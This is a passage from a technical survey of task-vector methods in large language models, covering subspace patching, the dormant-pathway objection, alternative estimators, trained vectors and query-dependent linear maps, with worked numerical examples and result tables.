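and took its singular value decomposition. The leading directions are those in which the hidden state varies most consistently with the answer. Keeping enough of them to reach 98% of the total squared singular values gave 68–73 directions out of 4,096.

They then patched the clean state into the baseline run in three ways: completely, only inside this subspace, and only outside it. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B (layer 27, 45 directions) and with a translation task in Llama (layer 30, 92 directions). The translation demonstrations gave English words with their French or Spanish equivalents without naming the language, and the baseline prompt used the other language.

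| Accuracy | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Clean prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Complete state patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Only the subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Only the rest patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |

In the main experiment, a subspace with fewer than 2% of the dimensions restored 78.8% of the gap between the baseline and the clean prompt, and the remaining dimensions restored none of it. For translation, the subspace restored only 40.5% of the gap.

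In a second test, Tang and colleagues used entities that take part in two relations. While the model processed a prompt for one relation, they swapped in the same entity's hidden state from a prompt for the other and counted how often the model gave the other relation's answer. Without an edit, it did so 2.5% of the time. Swapping only the state's component in the task subspace raised this to 58.8%, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace built from an unrelated task. Swapping the complete state worked in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other. In the translation task, swapping the subspace component changed the output language 65–67% of the time, close to the 72% for the complete state.

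In another experiment, the space outside the subspace also carried usable information, though less than the subspace did. Tang and colleagues took the change that demonstrations cause in the hidden state and added only the part outside the subspace to a run without demonstrations. Accuracy was 39% when the change came from one demonstration and 58% when it came from 12. Adding only the part inside the subspace gave 51% and about 66%.

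A more basic question is whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer. The basis comes from directions that vary with the correct answer, and after layer 30 the model has only one or two layers left to compute a new answer. The patched state also comes from a prompt with the same query, so if the query is "France", the state probably already contains "Paris" by that layer. Copying "Paris" would restore accuracy just as well as copying "give the capital". The swaps have the same weakness, because the inserted state belongs to the same entity and may already contain the other relation's answer.

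Tang and colleagues report that hidden states in the subspace cluster by relation and not by prompt format, while the rest of the hidden state shows more of the format. But this clustering could also come from the answers, since answers to the same relation are all capitals or all languages in every format. A better test would take the clean state from a different query, as Hendel and colleagues did with their dummy queries. Patching the subspace from "France" into "Japan" would produce "Tokyo" if the subspace carried the relation and "Paris" if it carried the answer. Averaging over many queries reduces this problem because the individual answers largely cancel, so averages are a natural starting point for the same experiment at an earlier layer.

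### The dormant-pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection. Even when a subspace edit changes the output exactly as predicted, it may do so by activating a *dormant parallel pathway*, a route to the output that the model does not normally use for this feature. The variation that drives this pathway can come from a subspace that has no causal connection to the output.

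To see how this can happen, add a third number that is always zero to the two-number example from the start of this section. French states are then (1, 1, 0) and antonym states are (−1, −1, 0). The later layers ignore the first number and compute the second plus twice the third, which gives +1 for French and −1 for antonyms. The third number is the dormant pathway because it can affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

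Suppose a French state is patched into an antonym run along the direction (1, 0, 1). The two states differ along this direction only in the first number, which does not affect the output. But the patch adds (1, 0, 1), so it also changes the third number. The result is (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, the same as for French. The direction (1, 0, 1) therefore appears to carry the task, although the second number, which actually carries it, has not changed.

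Several common controls fail to detect this. A random direction would usually have a much smaller effect, so (1, 0, 1) would pass a comparison with one. Patching everything outside the direction gives (0, 1, −1) and an output of 1 − 2 = −1, so the rest of the state appears to contain nothing useful. When effects are additive, a subspace that produces the full effect leaves none for the rest, whether the pathway is normal or dormant. Suppression doesn't detect it either. Removing the direction (1, 0, 1) from the antonym state gives (−0.5, −1, 0.5), whose output is 0, so the model appears to depend on that direction. Reversing the labels would reverse the output, as it would for a genuine task direction.

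Two other checks do separate the cases. The first is whether the edited states resemble natural ones. Patching along (1, 0, 1) changes the third number to 1, although it is 0 in every unedited state. The second is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers read. For (1, 0, 1), that part is the third number, which is the same in both states, so patching it has no effect. For (1, 1, 0), the direction found by averaging, that part is the second number, and patching it alone still changes the output correctly.

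The averaging method is therefore partly protected against dormant pathways, because centring removes any direction that does not vary between tasks, apart from sampling error. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most lacks this protection and may even tend to select dormant pathways. The cross-covariance basis would also exclude constant directions if the researchers first subtracted the means, but the formula of Tang and colleagues does not include this step.

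The protection is incomplete because later layers are nonlinear. An edit can combine a task mixture with a context that would never produce it, and this combination may activate units that are normally inactive. Suppression with γ above one carries a greater risk because it pushes states beyond their usual range. In Yan and colleagues' evidence, the directions found by maximising the loss are the most vulnerable to this problem. However, the residual stream probably has few directions that the rest of the network completely ignores. In the small models, each MLP reads the stream's 128 numbers through 512 units, and every later layer reads them again.

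In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the scope of the objection. They defend methods such as distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by training it to produce the desired change in output. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. The averaged direction (1, 1, 0) suggests why this matters, since it also includes an ignored number. A rule that rejected every direction with an ignored part would therefore reject a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

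The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, and they discuss what further evidence it needs. Wu and colleagues credit the examples from Makelov and colleagues with advancing the field. Later papers, including *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), still cite the objection, and Tang and colleagues give it as a reason for including control subspaces. Their random and unrelated subspaces show that the result is specific to the learned directions, but an effect that works through a dormant pathway could also pass those controls, as the three-number example shows.

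For the small models, the best answer to the objection is that the basis was built without using the output, the coordinates follow the posterior in unedited runs, and the predictions follow the coordinates after replacement. Comparing the replaced states with natural ones at the same layer would strengthen this answer. Sequences that leave the model uncertain between two tasks would provide natural mixtures for that comparison.

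## When one average per task is not enough, and what to use instead

Most of the evidence so far depends on task vectors computed as averages. Another estimator might give different vectors, and some tasks may not have a single vector to estimate. A researcher may also want a vector that makes the model perform a task well, rather than one that describes the model's state.

### Other ways to estimate the same vectors

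Yan and colleagues compared the averages with three other estimators at layer 3 of the three-task Markov model. They kept the token effects and the coordinate calculation the same, so only the task vectors differed.

*Diagonal linear discriminant analysis* starts from the averages and divides each number by its standard deviation within tasks, so that noisy numbers count for less. It is called "diagonal" because it ignores correlations between the numbers. The other two estimators, the label-free ones mentioned earlier, use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the directions in which hidden states vary most. They then sort the states into three clusters, whose centres serve as task vectors. One accounts for the current token before finding these directions, while the other pools all the states.

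| Estimator | Needs task labels | R² of the mixture fit | Hellinger distance from the posterior | KL divergence after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.062 |
| Diagonal discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | about the same |
| PCA with the token fixed | No | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| PCA on pooled states | No | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors | No | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.223 |

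The first three methods are practically interchangeable here. Rescaling turned some task vectors by up to 20 degrees (a cosine of 0.94), but it changed the coordinates by at most 0.012 on average. These methods could have given different results from the averages, unlike the regression on task labels, which has to reproduce them.

The label-free result is more informative. The clusters matched the tasks even though the clustering used no labels, so the three-way grouping must exist in the hidden states. However, this was an easy case for clustering because there were only three tasks, all well separated late in the sequence, and the number of clusters was known.

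### Why pooling mixes tasks and tokens

PCA finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, whether or not the task causes that variation. Suppose the task adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0) to a hidden state, the current token adds (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8), and all four combinations are equally common. The states are then (1.6, 0.8), (0.4, −0.8), (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). They vary most along (2, 1), halfway between the task direction and the token direction. The second and third states come from different tasks, but both have a coordinate of zero along (2, 1), so the first principal component does not separate them.

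If we first subtract each token's mean state, only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain, and the leading component is the task direction. Pooling could lose the task direction even if it were perpendicular to the token direction. When the token causes more variation than the task, the first components describe tokens, and keeping only those would discard the task.

At layer 3 of the Markov model, the token and the task cause similar amounts of variation. Pooling did moderate damage with three tasks but severe damage in a model also trained on 64 minor ones. In that model, the largest coordinate from pooled PCA matched the most probable task at 51% of positions, compared with 99% when PCA accounted for the token and 100% for the averages.

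A method that needs no labels is useful when nobody has a list of the tasks, or when a researcher suspects that one label covers two tasks. In word-task prompts, the query word, format and length could also produce clusters, so a researcher would need some labelled prompts to interpret them. If all the prompts have labels, averages are simpler and work just as well.

### Tasks with several steps

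Most of the word tasks in earlier sections have short answers that the model can begin correctly from one hidden state. To test a wider range, Tikhonov and colleagues built 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. A language model selected instructions that allowed at least 30 different, checkable examples, and language models then wrote 30 input-output pairs for each.

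For each test, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B seven examples and saved the hidden state at the final arrow. They patched that state into a prompt that contained only an eighth input, and another language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. They repeated this ten times per task. When they compared layers on 1,000 tasks, layer 15 worked best, but its average correctness score was still below 3.

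The vector worked well for translating a sentence into French, classifying a headline by topic and turning a statement into a command. It failed at labeling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. The model did this when given demonstrations, but with the vector it only repeated the sentence. Scores for format were generally higher than scores for correctness, so the vector often carried information about what kind of answer to give, but not enough to get the answer right.

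These vectors came from single prompts, so noise could explain some of the failures, and averaging might help. Tikhonov and colleagues considered this possibility but suspected that complex tasks have a separate vector for each step. They tested this with the car descriptions mentioned earlier, which the model had to turn into records of colour, city and model. In one condition, they patched in the usual vector at the arrow. In the other, they patched in a state from the matching place in a demonstration's record just before each token. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions:

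| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The field names are weak evidence because they are the same in every record, so the patched state may simply contain the next word. The values are more convincing because a state taken just before "Berlin" in the demonstration led the model to write "Sydney" for a car in Sydney. That state must have carried something like "now give the city". The comparison still gives the step-by-step vectors an advantage, since they edit the model before every token and the usual vector edits it only once.

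For a task like this, a researcher can average the hidden states separately at each position in the output and treat each step as its own task. This requires answers with a fixed structure, because the steps in one free-text answer have no obvious counterparts in another.

### The single-demonstration argument

Some tasks with one-token answers are also difficult for a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives this from its conjecture that a patched vector acts as one demonstration. The argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, in which inputs x and outputs y are lists of numbers. With n demonstrations, one attention layer predicts Wx for a query x, where W is proportional to

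y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ.

Each demonstration contributes its output, weighted by how similar its input is to the query x. After patching, there is only one demonstration, whose input x* and output y* are weighted sums of the original inputs and outputs. The matrix becomes y*x*ᵀ, which has rank one, and the prediction becomes (x*·x)y*, so every query gets a multiple of the same output y*.

A rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y is x or −x. Every output of the matrix is a multiple of one vector, so if it produces both x and y, then y = cx for some number c. The matrix maps x to cx, so it maps cx to c²x. This has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1.

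To test this in a real model, the researchers combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. In the case-swapping task, for example, "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". They gave Llama-7B ten demonstrations or a vector extracted from such a prompt:

| Task | Forward: demonstrations / vector | Reverse: demonstrations / vector | Both directions: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
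| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present tense to *-ing* form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 / 0.73 |

Case swapping is the clearest failure, because the model does it perfectly with demonstrations. With the vector, it produces the right letter in the wrong case. The two exceptions are copying and antonyms, which the researchers match to the special cases y = x and y = −x.

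The linear model cannot be the full explanation. A rank-one matrix could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" were multiples of each other, yet Llama-7B did this with 91% accuracy from a single vector. It presumably learned the letter pairs during training, so the vector only has to select that knowledge.

Another explanation fits the same results. A prompt with examples in both directions may produce a vector partway between "to upper case" and "to lower case", as the mixed prompts in an earlier section did. The model could then determine the letter but not its case. Antonyms would be an exception because "hot → cold" and "cold → hot" follow the same rule. If so, a researcher should build a separate average for each direction and choose between them for each query.

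A patched vector can also be much more accurate than one real demonstration. On grammar tasks in Llama-13B, the vector reached 85% accuracy and one demonstration reached 56%. On factual tasks, both reached about 69%. The accuracy of one demonstration is therefore not an upper limit for the vector. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a combination of ten demonstrations can be more informative than any one of them.

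The researchers also tried several vectors at once. They kept a few demonstrations in the prompt and replaced the hidden state at each arrow with a vector from a different prompt. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five. The improvement is small, and producing the five vectors takes five additional prompts.

### Attention-head sums and trained vectors

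The function vectors of Todd and colleagues were the first major alternative to averaging whole hidden states. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. Researchers select the heads by testing each one separately for its effect on the correct answer. The sum leaves out most of what the hidden state contains besides the task, but testing heads separately can miss those that matter only in combination.

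Later comparisons are less favourable to function vectors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* compared several methods on eight text-classification datasets. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, function vectors took 199 seconds to extract and reached 66.8% accuracy. Single hidden states, extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method, took 28 seconds and reached 70.8%. Without any vector, the model scored 63.5%.

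The trained vectors mentioned earlier, from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do not come from the model's activations at all. Yang and colleagues add a vector θ to a hidden state in a prompt without demonstrations and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ),

where x is the query and y the correct answer. The model's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the numbers in θ, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.

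At layer 16 of this model, the trained vectors had an average accuracy of 83.5% on seven datasets. Vectors extracted from hidden states reached 37.8%, function vectors 37.3%, and ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations slightly under 80%. Adding the vector at the fourth token instead of the last reduced the trained version's accuracy to 78.4% and that of the other two to below 3%. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted ones usually fail, so a failed patch in a late layer does not prove that the remaining layers cannot use a task vector.

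Training requires correct answers and a separate run for each task, layer and position. Using more vectors can also lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained vectors for five positions and many layers together, accuracy fell to 51.4%, probably because the vectors overfitted on the simplest tasks.

### A correction that depends on the query

The methods above add the same vector to every query. *Distributional Alignment* instead fits a linear map that produces a different vector for each one:

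1. Run the model on 256 unlabelled queries, once with 30 demonstrations and once without.
2. Record the last token's final-layer hidden state in both runs. Call the state without demonstrations h₀ and the one with them h₁.
3. Find the matrix W for which Wh₀ best predicts the difference h₁ − h₀. The method uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
4. For a new query, run the model without demonstrations and replace h₀ with h₀ + Wh₀.

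The goal is to match the predictions the model makes when given demonstrations, so the queries need no correct answers. The paper measures success by the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy for all four earlier methods it examined.

The abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 9.2%, which is the percentage-point difference between the map and the best earlier method on LLaMA-2-13B (79.5% compared with 70.2%). On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gain was 4.7 points, from 70.8% to 75.5%. Ordinary prompts with demonstrations reached about 83% on both models, so the map recovers much of their benefit but not all of it. The map takes about a tenth as long per query as a prompt with 30 demonstrations.

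In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the map W has almost 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for one task vector. It works at the final layer, where only the output step remains, so it has to supply the effect of the demonstrations itself instead of relying on later layers to carry out the task. This makes it practical for fast prediction but less informative about how the middle layers represent a task.

### Sparse features and subspaces

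A sparse autoencoder, like the one Kharlapenko and colleagues used, can also split a task's average into features. These would show what tasks have in common, such as the shared translation feature that centring can remove. But this requires an autoencoder trained on the same model and layer, and the features never reproduce the hidden state exactly. An average may also be an unusual input for an autoencoder trained on single states.

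Another approach, used by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *HeadEdit*, is to pair a desirable and an undesirable answer to the same prompt. For each pair, they subtract the hidden state for the desirable answer from the one for the undesirable answer, which cancels much of the prompt's content. They then subtract the mean difference, apply a singular value decomposition and keep the leading directions. When the model is in use, they suppress these directions by replacing the final hidden state h with h − αPh.

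This method finds how the differences vary between prompts. If every pair differed by the same vector, subtracting the mean would leave nothing, and the average would be the right choice. The subspace is useful when a behaviour takes several forms. On Qwen3-4B, using the subspace reduced unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9% and raised correct decisions about tools from 57.0% to 66.1%. Adding the average difference instead left correct decisions at 57.0%. He et al. needed 400 to 550 pairs for stable gains on another task, and they chose the strength of the edit using separate data.

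Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, search directly for the smallest subspace that preserves a task. They replace every token's hidden state at one layer with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the mean state over neutral text and the columns of U span the subspace. Gradient descent adjusts U until the model's predictions on the task match its unedited ones. The search needs no correct answers, but it has to run separately for each layer and number of dimensions.

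The task was to judge whether short logical arguments were valid. Two dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B were enough to keep average accuracy at 99% on arguments with new content. Removing those dimensions reduced accuracy to 51%, about chance, but barely changed performance on factual questions and arithmetic.

The reasoning itself may take more than one or two dimensions, even though the subspace is this small. The answer is either "valid" or "invalid", so one dimension can carry it once the earlier layers have worked it out. In Qwen, a simple linear classifier could already read an argument's validity almost perfectly from layer 21. The subspace may therefore hold the result instead of the method, which was also the concern with the cross-covariance subspace in the previous section. At Qwen's last tested layer, the subspace mainly affected the answer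 labels. Removing it ruined the model's answers to factual questions when it had to answer with 1 or 2, but not when it had to answer the same questions with A or B.

### Describing a task and performing it

These methods can either describe what the model represents, for example by estimating which task a hidden state reflects, or make the model perform a task. The best vector for one purpose can work poorly for the other.

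The best direction for reading a task from a state can differ from the best direction for changing the task. Suppose the first number in a state is the task (+1 or −1) plus random noise, and the second number is the same noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the task exactly, so (1, −1) is the ideal direction for reading. But changing the task from −1 to +1 means adding (2, 0), the difference between the two tasks' average states. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the task.

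The direction that changes the output most can also be different. In the previous section's three-number example, the averages gave (1, 1, 0), and the output was the second number plus twice the third. The output rises fastest along (0, 1, 2), so a method that trains a vector to change the output would mostly change the third number. That number is always zero in natural states, so the vector would describe the model badly even though it would control it very well.

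Experiments show both kinds of mismatch. Yan et al. found that pooled PCA matched the posterior as well as the averages did, but its vectors were clearly worse for replacement. He et al. found a larger gap. They measured how well eight coordinates predicted whether a prompt needed a tool, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Their subspace scored 0.81, and random subspaces of the same size scored 0.71. Larger random subspaces predicted behaviour better still, but editing along them had almost no effect, even after they matched the overall size of the change in the output scores.

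Trained vectors outperformed ordinary prompts with demonstrations, so they cannot be only a copy of what demonstrations produce in the model. If demonstrations lead a model to a wrong answer, an accurate description of their effect should reflect that error, while a vector trained on correct answers should fix it. The linear map has a third target, which is to reproduce the predictions made with demonstrations, including the wrong ones.

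A researcher can check how far the aims diverge by projecting a trained vector onto the averaged task subspace. The higher the R², the more the vector works along directions that normally distinguish the tasks. If R² is low, the vector relies mainly on other directions, so its success would provide little evidence about the averages.

| Aim | Data available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Measure which known task a hidden state resembles | Prompts labelled by task | Centred averages |
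| Look for tasks without labels | Mixed sequences with known current tokens | PCA with the token fixed, then clustering |
| Describe a task with several steps | Answers with a fixed structure | A separate average for each step |
| Find what tasks have in common | A sparse autoencoder for the model and layer | Sparse features |
| Find a small subspace that is enough for a task | Task prompts, control tasks and access to gradients | An optimised subspace |
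| Make the model perform a simple task at low cost | Prompts with demonstrations | An averaged hidden state or a sum of attention-head outputs |
| Get the highest accuracy on one task | Queries with correct answers and access to gradients | A trained vector |
| Approximate the effect of demonstrations with faster predictions | Demonstrations and a few hundred unlabelled queries | A linear map |
| Correct a behaviour that varies between prompts | Hundreds of pairs of good and bad answers | A paired-difference subspace |
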